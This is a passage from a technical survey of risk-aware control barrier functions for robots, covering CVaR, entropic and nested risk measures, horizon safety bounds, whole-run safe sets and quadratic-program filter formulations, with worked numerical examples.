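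Coherence matters in a more general version, where Singletary and colleagues replace the constant α with a function α(·) that is increasing and convex, is zero at zero and stays below r at every positive r. A designer can use this function to let the score fall by a larger fraction when it is small than when it is large. Line 4 then requires ρ[α(h)] ≥ α(ρ[h]), which they take from a version of Jensen's inequality for coherent measures. In the worst-case form from the previous section, a coherent ρ is the lowest mean over a set of distributions Q. Under each Q, the mean of a convex function is at least the function of the mean. Because α(·) is also increasing, the inequality carries over to the lowest mean, which is ρ.

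### Why the result is nested

A designer would probably prefer a statement about the plain CVaR of h(xₜ). Chapman and Kalogerias (2022), in *Risk-Aware Stability of Discrete-Time Systems*, note that a nested measure can be difficult to interpret except in special cases such as the mean. One difficulty is that the nested CVaR can differ between two systems whose final scores have the same distribution. Suppose a robot's final score is −1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, and β = 0.05. If a single gust decides the outcome, the nested CVaR is −0.2. Suppose instead that a warning light comes on with probability 0.1, and that a breakdown follows a warning with probability 0.1 and never happens without one. After a warning, the CVaR is −1 because the probability of a breakdown is above β. The probability of a warning is also above β, so the nested CVaR at the start is −1.

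The nesting is also needed for time consistency. A sequence of risk assessments is time-consistent if a plan that will look at least as safe as another tomorrow in every situation also looks at least as safe today. In *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) recall that this is equivalent to building the assessment backwards from one-step measures. They also give a new proof of a theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer: if a time-consistent measure gives weight to every possible loss and its initial value depends only on the distribution of the final outcome, it must be entropic, a family that includes the mean. They show that this already holds with two steps. A filter based on CVaR therefore cannot have both time consistency and a guarantee that is simple to interpret.

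Chapman and Kalogerias make the opposite choice in a related problem, stability. They bound the plain risk of the state's distance from its target by a term that shrinks geometrically plus a constant due to the noise. Their sufficient conditions for this bound cover linear systems, while the barrier proof also applies to nonlinear ones.

### Entropic risk

Entropic risk fails positive homogeneity, so line 4 breaks. But the proof needs only one direction of the equality in that line, ρ[αX] ≥ α ρ[X], and entropic risk has that. It is concave for a score and gives zero for a score that is always zero. Blending X with zero therefore gives

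ρ[αX] = ρ[αX + (1 − α) × 0] ≥ α ρ[X] + (1 − α) ρ[0] = α ρ[X]

With this in line 4 the rest of the proof goes through unchanged.

With θ = 5, a robot on the slippery floor starts at one metre and always advances as far as the entropic filter allows. After two steps, the entropic risk of its score is 0.32, above the guaranteed 0.25. CVaR met its bound exactly in the same test. The results differ because halving a score more than halves its entropic penalty, which is 0.19 for w and 0.03 for w/2.

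In *Star-shaped Risk Measures*, Castagnoli, Cattelan and colleagues (2021) study the property on its own. They state it for losses, where it means that doubling a position at least doubles its risk, and they call such measures star-shaped. Convex risk measures and VaR are both star-shaped, and they argue that virtually every measure used in finance is too. The barrier theorem therefore needs only a monotone, star-shaped measure, which is a much weaker requirement than coherence.

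Entropic risk also avoids the difficulty with nesting, because its nested and ordinary values are equal. An entropic filter therefore gives a guarantee on the ordinary entropic risk of h(xₜ). *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) proves the underlying time consistency for constant θ. If θ changes during the run, for instance to be more careful near people, the one-step condition can still be used, but the guarantee can no longer be read as one on ordinary entropic risk.

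### Starting outside the safe set

If the robot starts with a negative score, the theorem still holds, but αᵗ h(x₀) rises towards zero without ever getting there. Singletary and colleagues add a push to the condition. They choose a number ε > 0 and require

ρ[h(next)] ≥ α h(now) + (1 − α) ε

(They write γ for α here.) A score that satisfies this at every state is a finite-time RCBF. Subtracting ε from both sides, which translation invariance allows, gives

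ρ[h(next) − ε] ≥ α (h(now) − ε)

This is the ordinary barrier condition for the stricter score h − ε, so the earlier proof applies to it directly:

ρᵗ[h(xₜ)] ≥ ε − αᵗ (ε − h(x₀))

The right-hand side is at least zero once αᵗ ≤ ε / (ε − h(x₀)). Taking logarithms, this happens as soon as

t ≥ ln((ε − h(x₀)) / ε) / ln(1/α)

With h(x₀) = −1, α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives ln 11 / ln 2 ≈ 3.46, which rounds up to four steps. The bound on the nested risk is −0.04 after three steps and 0.03 after four.

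To return faster, the robot has to back off by an extra (1 − α)ε at each state, which here is 5 cm. With ε = 0.5 the bound falls to two steps, but the extra retreat is 25 cm per step, which may be more than the motors can manage. Singletary and colleagues handle this by fixing α and raising ε until no control satisfies the condition. A robot already inside the safe set, with a score between 0 and ε, still has to improve its score, so the filter in effect enforces the smaller set where h ≥ ε.

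Singletary and colleagues give the formula as an upper bound on the arrival time, without rounding up. In their cart-pole example, α is 0.05, ε is 0.1 and the starting score is −0.2, so the formula gives ln 3 / ln 20 = 0.3667. The formula counts steps, so this result means that one step is enough. They read it as seconds and compare it with the 0.08 seconds that the simulated system took, but that comparison would require the length of a step.

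In this theorem, "reach" means only that the nested risk of the score is at least zero after a certain number of steps. The state may still be outside the safe set then, since under CVaR some of the worst outcomes can have negative scores. The version for several constraints in the same paper concludes that the state itself will be in the set at that time, which is more than the argument proves.

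### Several constraints at once

Robots usually have more than one thing to avoid. Suppose there are k scores h₁ to hₖ. If all of them must be non-negative, the designer can work with their minimum, which is non-negative exactly when every one of them is. Ahmadi and colleagues require

CVaR[min hᵢ(next)] ≥ α min hᵢ(now)

and use it for a walking robot between two walls.

The theorem then applies to the minimum as a single score. Each hᵢ is at least as large as the minimum in every outcome, so by monotonicity its nested CVaR is at least as large as the minimum's, and every constraint is CVaR-safe.

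Imposing the condition on each score separately is weaker than imposing it on their minimum. Suppose two scores are each −1 with probability 0.02 and 1 otherwise, and are never −1 in the same outcome. At β = 0.05, each has a CVaR of 0.2. Their minimum is −1 when either score is, so the two probabilities add to 0.04 and the CVaR of the minimum is −0.6.

The condition on the minimum is more lenient in another respect. If a robot is on a dry floor, five metres from the left wall and one metre from the right, and α = 0.5, separate conditions let it move at most 2.5 m to the left in one step. The condition on the minimum requires only that both distances stay at or above 0.5 m, so the robot may move 4.5 m. A designer who wants early braking at every wall as well as a joint guarantee has to impose both kinds of condition. The scores also need comparable units, because the minimum compares them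 directly. If one score is in metres and another in centimetres, the first will almost always be smaller, and the second will rarely affect the condition.

For constraints of which only one has to hold, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, the designer uses the maximum instead:

CVaR[max hᵢ(next)] ≥ α max hᵢ(now)

The nested CVaR of the maximum is then at least zero, again by the theorem. Ahmadi and colleagues then conclude that the inequality holds for at least one i. But the printed inequality still contains the maximum, so it does not depend on i. The conclusion naturally reads as a claim that some particular constraint is CVaR-safe by itself, which is false.

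Let h₁ be a robot's distance to the left of a thin pole and h₂ its distance to the right, so that h₂ = −h₁. The robot starts one metre to one side. At each step a gust puts it one metre to the left or right of the pole, with equal chance. The maximum of h₁ and h₂ is always 1, so the condition holds easily. But h₁ and h₂ are each −1 half of the time. Both have a CVaR of −1 at β = 0.05 and a negative CVaR at every β below 1, so neither constraint is safe on its own.

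The guarantee still holds for the union of the two sets. The robot satisfies one constraint or the other, depending on the wind. A designer can get a stronger guarantee by waiting to choose a constraint. Beiglböck and colleagues prove a locality lemma, which shows that a monotone, translation-invariant measure can treat each situation already known before a step separately. So the filter can enforce the condition on the maximum for the first s steps, check which score is then the largest, and enforce the ordinary condition on that score alone from then on. If controls exist to do this, the nested risk of the chosen score, measured from the start, is at least αᵗ times the original maximum. The choice may depend on what has happened up to step s, but the designer cannot name the constraint in advance.

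In the pole example no such controls exist, because the gust returns at every step. A robot that can shelter on one side after the first gust would have them. Singletary and colleagues state the minimum and maximum rules for general coherent risk measures. They omit the proofs, but their only claim, that the combined set is safe, is correct.

### Safe starting states for a whole run

The barrier method uses a score supplied by the designer and checks one step at a time. Chapman and co-authors instead use optimal control to compute the starting states from which some controller could keep the risk of an entire run acceptable. They proposed this idea in *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2019), for systems with finitely many controls and disturbances.

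*Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues, 2021) defines a risk-sensitive safe set using the lowest score that the system reaches during a run of fixed length. A starting state belongs to the set if some control policy makes the CVaR of that lowest score at least −r, where r is the average violation that the designer will tolerate in the worst fraction β of runs. (The paper uses costs and the upper tail, so its formula requires the CVaR of the highest cost to be at most r.) If the cost is 1 outside the safe set and 0 inside, then at β = 1 the definition reduces to a limit on the probability of leaving the safe set during the run.

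CVaR-safety constrains the score at each time separately, whereas the whole-run test concerns the lowest score in a run. On the slippery floor, a robot that starts from one metre and always advances as far as the CVaR filter permits has a nested CVaR of 0.5ᵗ after t steps. This is always positive, so the robot is CVaR-safe forever. But every skid takes it over the line, to a score of −0.14 or lower. After six steps, 5.9 per cent of runs include a skid, so the worst 5 per cent all contain a violation. The CVaR of the lowest score is therefore negative, and the robot fails the whole-run test with r = 0.

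*Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) lies between the two approaches. It limits the CVaR of the next state's distance from the safe set at each step, as a barrier condition does, but finds the acceptable starting states by working backwards in time.

Whole-run CVaR is hard to optimise because it is not time-consistent. Ordinary dynamic programming works backwards from the last step, finding the best control for each state. With whole-run CVaR, the best control at a late step also depends on the history, because the same state may occur in one of the worst runs or in a good one.

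Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021), in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, solve this exactly. They start from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with its trial threshold z. In terms of a score, the task for each fixed z is to minimise the average amount by which the lowest score falls short of z. Because this is an ordinary mean, dynamic programming can minimise it if the state also includes the lowest score so far. They solve the problem for a range of z and keep the best result. The solutions for each z do not depend on β or r, so one set of computations yields the safe sets for every level.

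Computing the sets requires a lot of computation. In one example, a stormwater system with two tanks and a valve runs for an hour in steps of three minutes. Although the system has only two state variables, computing the sets for four possible designs took about 54 hours on 30 processor cores.

The earlier method of Bonalli and the other co-authors is an approximation that takes about ten minutes per design on a laptop. It rests on the inequality

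CVaR[lowest score] ≥ −(1/θ) ln( (1/β) E[ Σ exp(−θ h(xₜ)) ] )

where the sum runs over all times in the run. For a single score, the right-hand side is the expression that EVaR maximises over θ, so it cannot exceed CVaR. The sum stands in for the largest of its terms, which can only lower the bound further. In return the quantity inside the logarithm is the mean of a sum of costs, and dynamic programming can minimise that on the original state without any memory of the past. Every starting state that this method accepts belongs to the exact set, but it also rejects some good ones.

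The approximation can distort comparisons between designs. At β = 0.05 and a tolerance of one foot of water, replacing the valve with a pump increased the number of safe starting states by 210 per cent under the exact method and 360 per cent under the approximation. The pump ranked first, a larger second tank next and an extra outlet last under both methods. Chapman, Fauß and Smith recommend the approximation for screening many designs and the exact method for studying a few.

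Neither method replaces a barrier filter on a moving robot. Dynamic programming needs memory and time that grow very quickly with the number of state variables, and a walking robot has dozens. A barrier filter solves one small problem per step and has no fixed end time, but a designer must supply a score that satisfies the condition everywhere. The whole-run approach finds the safe starting states itself, and its guarantee covers the worst moment of the run.

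## Turning one-step risk into the chance of a safe run

An operator usually wants to know the horizon risk, which is the probability that the robot leaves the safe set at some point during a run of T steps. A lower bound on nested risk is not a probability. A CVaR filter does limit the horizon risk, but the argument starts from a single step and does not use nested risk.

### From one step to T steps

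Suppose the robot is in the safe set and the filter has found a control with CVaR[h(next)] ≥ α h(now). The right-hand side is at least zero, so h(next) averages at least zero over the worst fraction β of outcomes. That average would be negative if h(next) were negative in a fraction β or more of outcomes, so the chance of leaving the safe set at the next step is below β.

VaR and EVaR filters guarantee the same limit of β, but the VaR filter permits the longest advance at any given β.

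Mestres and colleagues extend the one-step limit to a whole run. The probability that every step is safe equals the probability that the first is safe, times the probability that the second is safe given that the first was, and so on. Each factor is at least 1 − β, so

P[safe for T steps] ≥ (1 − β)ᵀ

The proof is for the set-probability condition, but the result also holds for CVaR because the CVaR condition is stricter. Unlike the induction proof for nested risk, this proof requires the condition only inside the safe set, since a run that has left the set already counts as a failure. Failures at different steps need not be independent, but the bound of β must hold whatever has happened so far, so the noise may depend on the past only through the state.

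The table shows the guaranteed chance of a safe run for a robot that receives ten commands per second.

| Run | Steps | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.0001 | β needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 | 60% | 90% | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 99% | 0.0001 |
| 100 seconds | 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.004% | 90% | 0.00001 |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 2.7% | 0.0000003 |

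A one-step risk bound of β = 0.01 guarantees only a 37 per cent chance of staying safe over 100 steps. To keep the risk over T steps to at most ε, β must be no more than 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/T), which is close to ε/T when ε is small. Doubling the controller's rate from ten to twenty commands per second doubles the number of steps in a ten-second run, so β has to be roughly halved to keep the same guarantee.

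With several obstacles, the designer can give obstacle i its own level βᵢ. By the union bound, the chance of hitting at least one of them at the next step is at most the sum of the βᵢ. Wang and colleagues put this sum in place of β in the formula. For a 99 per cent chance of safety over 100 steps among five obstacles, each obstacle gets a β of about 0.00002. The union bound holds whether or not the obstacles move independently, but it counts twice a gust that would push the robot into two of them. A CVaR condition on the minimum of the scores avoids the double counting, because one β then covers all the obstacles.

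### How far the bound is from the truth

On the slippery floor, a robot that always advances as far as the CVaR filter allows at β = 0.05 crosses the line only when it skids, which happens in 1 per cent of steps. Its true chance of completing 100 steps without crossing the line is 37 per cent, while the guaranteed minimum is 0.6 per cent.

When β drops to 0.01, the worst 1 per cent of outcomes are exactly the skids, so the CVaR of w is −1 and the filter plans for the worst case. The robot keeps two metres away and never leaves the safe set, however long it runs. The formula still guarantees only a 37 per cent chance of a safe run over 100 steps.

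Part of the gap comes from using CVaR only to limit a probability. If the next score is Gaussian, Wang and colleagues show that the CVaR condition limits the exit chance to

Φ(−κ), where κ = φ(Φ⁻¹(β)) / β

Here φ is the standard normal density, Φ is its cumulative distribution, and κ is the number of standard deviations by which the CVaR lies below the mean. At β = 0.01, κ is 2.67 and the exit chance is at most 0.39 per cent instead of 1 per cent. This raises the guaranteed chance of a safe run over 100 steps from 37 to 68 per cent. A guarantee of 99 per cent needs a β of about 0.00027 instead of 0.0001. The guarantee is still weak when β is large. Wang and colleagues allow a total β of 0.5 at each tenth of a second in their trials. Over one second, the simple formula then guarantees a safe run with a chance of about 0.1 per cent, and the Gaussian version about 10 per cent.

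The rest of the gap comes from treating every step as if the robot stood at the boundary. Mestres and colleagues simulated 400 runs of a four-legged robot in a corridor for each of several filters, with a permitted failure probability of 0.1 per step. Over 20 steps the formula guarantees only a 12 per cent chance of safety, so up to 88 per cent of runs could fail, but far fewer did. Mestres and colleagues give three likely reasons: the filters used limited knowledge of the noise, some replaced the average score with a cautious estimate, and the bound is applied to each state separately instead of to the whole trajectory.

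### What nested CVaR measures

Nested CVaR does use the whole trajectory, but as the warning-light example showed, it can be much lower than plain CVaR. The gap can widen with every step. Suppose two independent steps of noise are each −1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and β = 0.1. Their sum is −2 with probability 0.01 and −1 with probability 0.18, so its CVaR is

(0.01 × (−2) + 0.09 × (−1)) / 0.1 = −1.1

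The nested calculation starts with the second step, whose CVaR is −1 whatever happened in the first. The first step also has a CVaR of −1, so the nested value is −2, which is the worst case and has a probability of 1 per cent. With ten such steps, the CVaR of the sum is −2.85, whereas the nested value is −10, an outcome with a probability of one in ten billion.

The difference arises because CVaR, written as a worst-case mean, can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most ten when β = 0.1. Nested CVaR can apply this factor at every step, so it multiplies the probability of the path with two slips by 100, from 0.01 to 1.

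For Gaussian noise, nested CVaR grows faster in magnitude with the number of steps T than plain CVaR does. If the steps are independent, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the CVaR of one step is −κσ, and nested CVaR adds these up to −κσT. The sum of the steps has standard deviation σ√T, so its plain CVaR is −κσ√T. With σ = 0.1 m, β = 0.05 and 100 steps, the plain value is −2.1 m and the nested value is −20.6 m, which is more than twenty standard deviations of the sum below its mean.

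When the retention rate is below 1, old noise fades, so the gap cannot grow without limit. Suppose the slips at the wall are Gaussian with σ = 0.1 m, α and β remain 0.5 and 0.05, and the robot starts at 0.41 m and always advances as far as the filter allows. The average distance stays at 0.41 m, with a standard deviation of at most 0.12 m. The nested CVaR of the distance shrinks towards zero, while the plain CVaR settles at 0.17 m. The chance of being over the line at any given step is below 0.02 per cent, so the robot has at least a 98 per cent chance of completing 100 steps safely, whereas the formula (1 − β)ᵀ guarantees only a 0.6 per cent chance.

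It would be natural to conclude that nested CVaR is simply a more cautious version of plain CVaR. It isn't always. Take β = 0.1 and a robot that finds its corridor blocked with probability 0.05. If the corridor is blocked, the final score is −1 for certain. If not, it is −10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. In both situations the CVaR of the final score is −1, so the nested value at the start is −1. The plain CVaR at the start is

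(0.0095 × (−10) + 0.05 × (−1)) / 0.1 = −1.45

If we add 1.2 to every score, the nested CVaR is positive but the plain CVaR is negative. A system can therefore be CVaR-safe in the sense of Ahmadi and colleagues even when the plain CVaR of its score is below zero.

If the nested CVaR at step t is at least zero, the robot is in the safe set at that step with probability at least (1 − β)ᵗ. The proof repeats the one-step argument at every level of the nesting. At β = 0.01 and t = 100, this bound is again 37 per cent. A plain CVaR of at least zero would guarantee a probability of more than 99 per cent at the same step.

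### The case for nesting

The blocked corridor also shows why many researchers accept these drawbacks. Suppose another run has a certain final score of −1.2. Under plain CVaR, the certain score ranks higher at the start, since −1.2 is above −1.45. One step later it ranks lower, since −1.2 is below −1, whether or not the corridor turns out to be blocked. A planner that uses plain CVaR would therefore choose the certain −1.2 even though it is sure to prefer the other run one step later.

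Chow and Pavone describe the same paradox with a different measure. Two moves each go up or down, and the cost is 100 if they differ and 0 if they match. The measure is the larger of two expected costs, one calculated with a 0.4 probability of "up" on each move and the other with 0.6. The risk is 48 at the start but 60 after either first move. A certain cost of 50 is therefore worse than the gamble at the start but better than it one step later. Nesting rules out such reversals, which is the reason Ahmadi and colleagues give for using nested CVaR. Singletary and colleagues restrict their theory to time-consistent measures.

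This is a good argument for a planner that compares whole courses of action. It is weaker for a safety filter, which looks only one step ahead and never compares plans, so it has no earlier choice to reverse. Nesting is useful for the filter mainly because it allows one-step conditions to be chained together in a proof. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems* goes further and calls standard CVaR unsuitable for risk-aware control because it "does not extend naturally to multi-stage problems". That seems too strong, since Chapman, Fauß and Smith optimise the CVaR of a whole run exactly, though slowly.

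### Entropic risk

Entropic risk needs separate treatment because its condition is really a statement about an exponential. Multiplying

−(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θ h(next))] ≥ α h(now)

by −θ and taking exponentials gives

E[exp(−θ h(next))] ≤ exp(−αθ h(now))

Call exp(−θh) the danger. It is 1 at the boundary, less than 1 inside the safe set and more than 1 outside. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a positive quantity exceeds 1 is at most its mean, so

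P[h(next) < 0] ≤ exp(−αθ h(now))

This bound tightens quickly with distance from the wall. With θ = 5 and α = 0.5, it falls below the 5 per cent of a CVaR or EVaR filter at β = 0.05 once the robot is more than 1.2 m away, and it is 0.7 per cent at two metres. At the boundary, however, the bound is 1 and useless, whereas CVaR and EVaR still limit the exit chance to β. A better proof would not fix this, because the entropic condition itself allows frequent exits there. At h = 0 and θ = 5, a control can satisfy the condition while putting the robot one millimetre over the line 99 times in a hundred and a metre inside it otherwise.

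Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025), in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, repair this with a margin ε > 0. They require the entropic risk of h(next) to be at least α h(now) + ε, which limits the exit chance to exp(−θε) even at the boundary. Over T steps the chance of safety is then at least

(1 − exp(−θ(α h(start) + ε))) × (1 − exp(−θε))ᵀ⁻¹

This is zero when ε = 0 and there is more than one step. Setting ε = ln(1/β)/θ makes the one-step limit equal to β, and the condition then implies the EVaR condition at level β.

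The margin can keep the robot farther from the wall than a worst-case filter would. On the slippery floor with θ = 5, guaranteeing a 99 per cent chance of a safe run over 100 steps requires ε = 1.84 m, and the robot stops advancing four metres from the wall. The worst-case filter lets it come within two metres and never fails. Raising θ to 50 reduces the four metres to 2.2 m, so most of the extra distance comes from a poor choice of θ.

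Lederer and colleagues also average over uncertainty about the model itself, and they multiply one-step probabilities as if the model were redrawn at each step. If the dynamics are unknown but fixed, earlier steps provide information about them, and the condition would have to hold given that information.

A different argument covers the whole run without a margin. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, divide the field into methods that constrain risk at each step and combine the steps with a union bound, and methods based on martingales, which follow the average of some quantity through the run. Entropic risk allows both approaches. A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value is never above its present value. In the driftless case, α = 1, the entropic condition makes the danger a supermartingale:

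E[exp(−θ h(next))] ≤ exp(−θ h(now))

The horizon bound follows in three steps.

1. Freeze the danger at its value when the robot first leaves the safe set. A frozen value no longer changes, so the process is still a supermartingale.
2. Its mean after T steps is therefore at most its starting value, exp(−θ h(start)).
3. In every run that has left the set, the frozen danger is above 1. The fraction of such runs cannot exceed the mean, so P[exit within T steps] ≤ exp(−θ h(start)).

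This is a case of Ville's inequality. T does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for a run of any length. A robot that starts one metre from the wall with θ = 5 has at most a 0.7 per cent chance of ever crossing the line. If it starts half a metre away, the bound is 8 per cent. Ville's inequality applies only to nonnegative processes, so martingale bounds for conditions on the mean often require h to be bounded above. The entropic bound does not need h to be bounded above, because an exponential is always positive.

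The drawback is that, with α = 1, the entropic filter makes the robot back away by at least 0.19 m at every step, forever. If the score has a maximum, noise at that maximum can only lower the score, so no control satisfies the condition there. The bound is therefore consistent with the fact that unbounded noise eventually pushes a machine out of any bounded set.

For α below 1, the same proof works if one follows exp(−θ αᵀ⁻ᵗ h(xₜ)) instead of the danger itself. Cosner and co-authors use the same weights αᵀ⁻ᵗ for conditions on the mean. By Jensen's inequality this new quantity is a supermartingale up to step T, which gives

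P[exit within T steps] ≤ exp(−θ αᵀ h(start))

For a robot starting one metre from the boundary, with θ = 5 and α = 0.99, the bound on the probability of failure over 100 steps is 16 per cent. With α = 0.5, the bound reaches 99.5 per cent after ten steps, because a small α lets the robot approach the boundary quickly and an entropic filter gives little protection there.

### Two meanings of "risk-aware"

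Some papers use "risk" to mean the horizon risk itself. In *Safety Under Uncertainty* (Black, Fainekos and colleagues, 2023), a "risk-aware control barrier function" limits the probability that a continuous-time system leaves the safe set within T seconds. *A Risk-Aware Control* uses the same name for a discrete-time condition on worst-case CVaR, where risk means a tail average at the next step.

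Black and colleagues were reacting to loose martingale bounds. They simulated a robot that had to stay inside a circle while its nominal controller drove it towards a goal outside. For two settings of an older filter, the theory allowed failure probabilities of 0.505 and 0.990 over one second. In 100,000 trials of each, the robot never left the circle. The older bound ignores the strength of the noise and can never fall below the starting value of the function B, which is 0 at the centre and 1 at the edge. (Here lower is safer.)

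Their filter instead divides the change in B into drift, which the controller influences, and accumulated noise. If the noise changes B by a standard deviation of at most η in one second, the chance that it ever raises B by a or more within T seconds is at most

1 − erf(a / (η√(2T)))

where erf is the error function. The filter keeps a running total of the drift and caps it, so that the remaining distance a is large enough for the risk the designer has chosen. Starting from B = 0.5 with η = 0.2 and no upward drift, the risk over one second is 1.2 per cent, whereas the older bound cannot go below 50 per cent. (The paper prints ηT where the formula should have η√T. The two agree for the one-second runs in the trials, but the printed version understates the risk of shorter runs.)

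The same number therefore means different things in the two kinds of filter. In the filter of Black and colleagues, a risk of 0.01 over ten seconds means a 99 per cent chance of staying safe throughout. A CVaR filter with β = 0.01 and ten commands per second guarantees a 37 per cent chance of staying safe over the same period.

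## Putting the condition into a convex program

At every time step, a CVaR filter searches for the control closest to u_nom that satisfies CVaR[h(next)] ≥ α h(now). The difficulty depends mostly on the shape of the admissible set, the set of controls that satisfy this condition. A set is convex if the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. If the admissible set is convex, a standard solver can find the closest control or prove that the set is empty. If it isn't, the solver may stop at a control that is only the best in its neighbourhood, or find nothing even though admissible controls exist.

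### Why the admissible set is convex

Lower-tail CVaR is concave in the score. For any two scores X and Y and any λ between 0 and 1,

CVaR[λX + (1 − λ)Y] ≥ λ CVaR[X] + (1 − λ) CVaR[Y]

This follows from the worst-case form, in which CVaR is the lowest mean over a set of distributions Q. Under any Q, the mean of the blend of X and Y is the same blend of their means. Those means are at least CVaR[X] and CVaR[Y], so the mean of the blend is at least that blend of CVaR[X] and CVaR[Y]. This holds for every Q, so it also holds for the lowest mean, which is the CVaR of the blend. The argument covers every coherent measure. Entropic risk is also concave, but VaR is not.

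Suppose that for each value of the noise, h(next) is affine in u, meaning a constant plus a fixed multiple of each component of u. Then a weighted average of two controls gives the same weighted average of their h(next) values, whatever the noise. If both controls satisfy the condition, the concavity of CVaR ensures that the CVaR for the averaged control is also at least α h(now). The averaged control is therefore admissible, so the set of admissible controls is convex.

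Ahmadi and colleagues assume that the score h is affine and that the next state has the form A(w)x + B(w)u + G(w), which makes h(next) affine in u. The matrices may depend on the noise w, so the model can represent a floor where the same command moves the robot by different amounts.

The condition gives a convex set of inputs u if h(next) is concave in u, because CVaR is monotone. With linear dynamics, this covers the corridor score 0.25 − y² and the minimum of several affine scores, which the filter uses when all the constraints must hold together. The maximum of several affine scores, which represents a choice such as "pass on the left or on the right", is convex, so it generally gives a nonconvex set.

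### The quadratic program

Let the noise take N values, with probabilities p₁ to p_N, and let hᵢ(u) be the next score if the i-th value occurs. These can be the values in a model or recorded samples with pᵢ = 1/N, provided there are enough samples to represent the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula expresses CVaR as a maximum over a threshold z, and the filter can search for z and u together. It also needs one slack variable sᵢ per sample, which stands for the amount by which that sample's score falls short of z. The program is

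minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over u, z and s₁, …, s_N

subject to

- sᵢ ≥ 0 and sᵢ ≥ z − hᵢ(u), for every i
- z − (1/β) Σ pᵢ sᵢ ≥ α h(now)
- u within the control limits

If every hᵢ is affine in u and the control limits are linear, all the constraints are linear. The objective is quadratic, so the problem is then a convex quadratic program. With two controls and 1,000 samples, it has 1,003 variables and 2,001 inequalities, plus the control limits.

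The program can enforce the condition without computing CVaR exactly. Because CVaR is the maximum over z, it is at least α h(now) whenever some z satisfies the program's constraints. Slacks larger than necessary only make those constraints harder to meet, so they cannot make a control that violates the condition feasible. Conversely, if a control satisfies the condition, setting z to the VaR and each slack to the actual shortfall satisfies every constraint.

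For the robot one metre from the wall, with α = 0.5, β = 0.05 and a nominal advance of 0.8 m, the three possible scores are 1 − u, 0.8 − u and −u. The program becomes

minimise (u − 0.8)²

subject to

- s₁ ≥ 0 and s₁ ≥ z − 1 + u
- s₂ ≥ 0 and s₂ ≥ z − 0.8 + u
- s₃ ≥ 0 and s₃ ≥ z + u
- z − 18.8 s₁ − s₂ − 0.2 s₃ ≥ 0.5

The coefficients in the last line are the probabilities 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01 divided by 0.05. For a given u, the best threshold is z = 0.8 − u, the score after a small slip. Then s₁ and s₂ are zero, s₃ is 0.8, and the last line becomes 0.8 − u − 0.16 ≥ 0.5. The solution is u = 0.14 with z = 0.66, the same limit as before. If the designer fixed z at 0.5 instead, every slack would have to be zero and the filter would become the worst-case filter, with a retreat of 0.5 m.

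The solver also returns a multiplier for each constraint, which measures how strongly that constraint affects the solution. Dividing the multipliers of the three shortfall constraints by that of the last line gives 0, 0.8 and 0.2. These are the probabilities in the worst-case distribution that defines CVaR, so they show an engineer which samples restrict the robot.

Often the program can be much smaller. If the noise only adds to the score and does not change the effect of the control, then h(next) = a·u + b + noise, and translation invariance reduces the condition to

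a·u + b + CVaR[noise] ≥ α h(now)

In cases like the wall example, the designer can compute CVaR[noise] once, before the robot starts. The filter then has one linear constraint and no slacks, however many samples there are. Slacks become necessary when the noise changes the robot's response to a command, or when several constraints are combined into one minimum. In the second case, each sample still needs only one slack, which must be at least as large as each constraint's shortfall in that sample.

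With a separate CVaR condition for each obstacle, each obstacle needs its own threshold and its own set of slacks. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions*, print a program with separate thresholds but only one slack per sample, shared by all the obstacles. This is safe but stricter than necessary, because each shared slack must cover the largest shortfall at any obstacle. (Their last line also has a minus sign where (1 − γ) should multiply the present score.)

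### What a chance constraint would allow

A chance constraint limits only the probability of a low score, and its admissible set can be disconnected even when every score is affine. Suppose a robot drives along a warehouse aisle and can move sideways by u metres, with |u| ≤ 2. In scenario A, which has probability 0.05, a forklift backs out of a bay on the left and the robot's score is u − 1. In scenario B, also with probability 0.05, a forklift backs out on the right and the score is −u − 1. Otherwise the aisle is clear and the score is 1. For simplicity, let the required score be zero.

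If the robot moves at least one metre to the right, it is safe in A and fails only in B, so the probability of failure is 0.05. The same is true on the left with A and B exchanged. Anywhere in between, it fails in both scenarios, so the probability is 0.10. At β = 0.05, the chance constraint therefore allows the intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, but nothing between them.

CVaR at β = 0.05 allows nothing at all. The worst 5 per cent of outcomes are those with the lower of the two forklift scores, so the CVaR is −1 − |u|, which is never above −1. At β = 0.20, the tail contains both scenarios and an equal amount of probability from the clear aisle:

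(0.05 × (u − 1) + 0.05 × (−u − 1) + 0.10 × 1) / 0.20 = 0

The control cancels out, so CVaR now allows the whole interval from −2 to 2. At every β below 0.20, it allows none of that interval. No β recovers the two intervals that the chance constraint allows, because a convex set that contains −1.5 and 1.5 must also contain 0.

Some of this loss is deliberate, since a robot that moves one metre right falls two metres short of safety in scenario B. But if all collisions are equally bad, the designer has given up good controls to get a problem that is easy to solve.

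With many samples, the chance constraint is much harder to solve because the solver has to decide which samples may fail. With 100 equally likely samples and β = 0.05, it can ignore any five, and there are about 75 million ways to choose them. Jiang and Xie (2020), in *ALSO-X is Better than CVaR*, describe the usual formulation as a mixed-integer program, in which a yes-or-no variable for each sample records whether its constraint must hold. They also cite a proof that chance-constrained problems are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves all of them in polynomial time.

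Some chance constraints are easy. If the noise is Gaussian, h(next) is affine in both the noise and the control, and β is below one half, the constraint becomes

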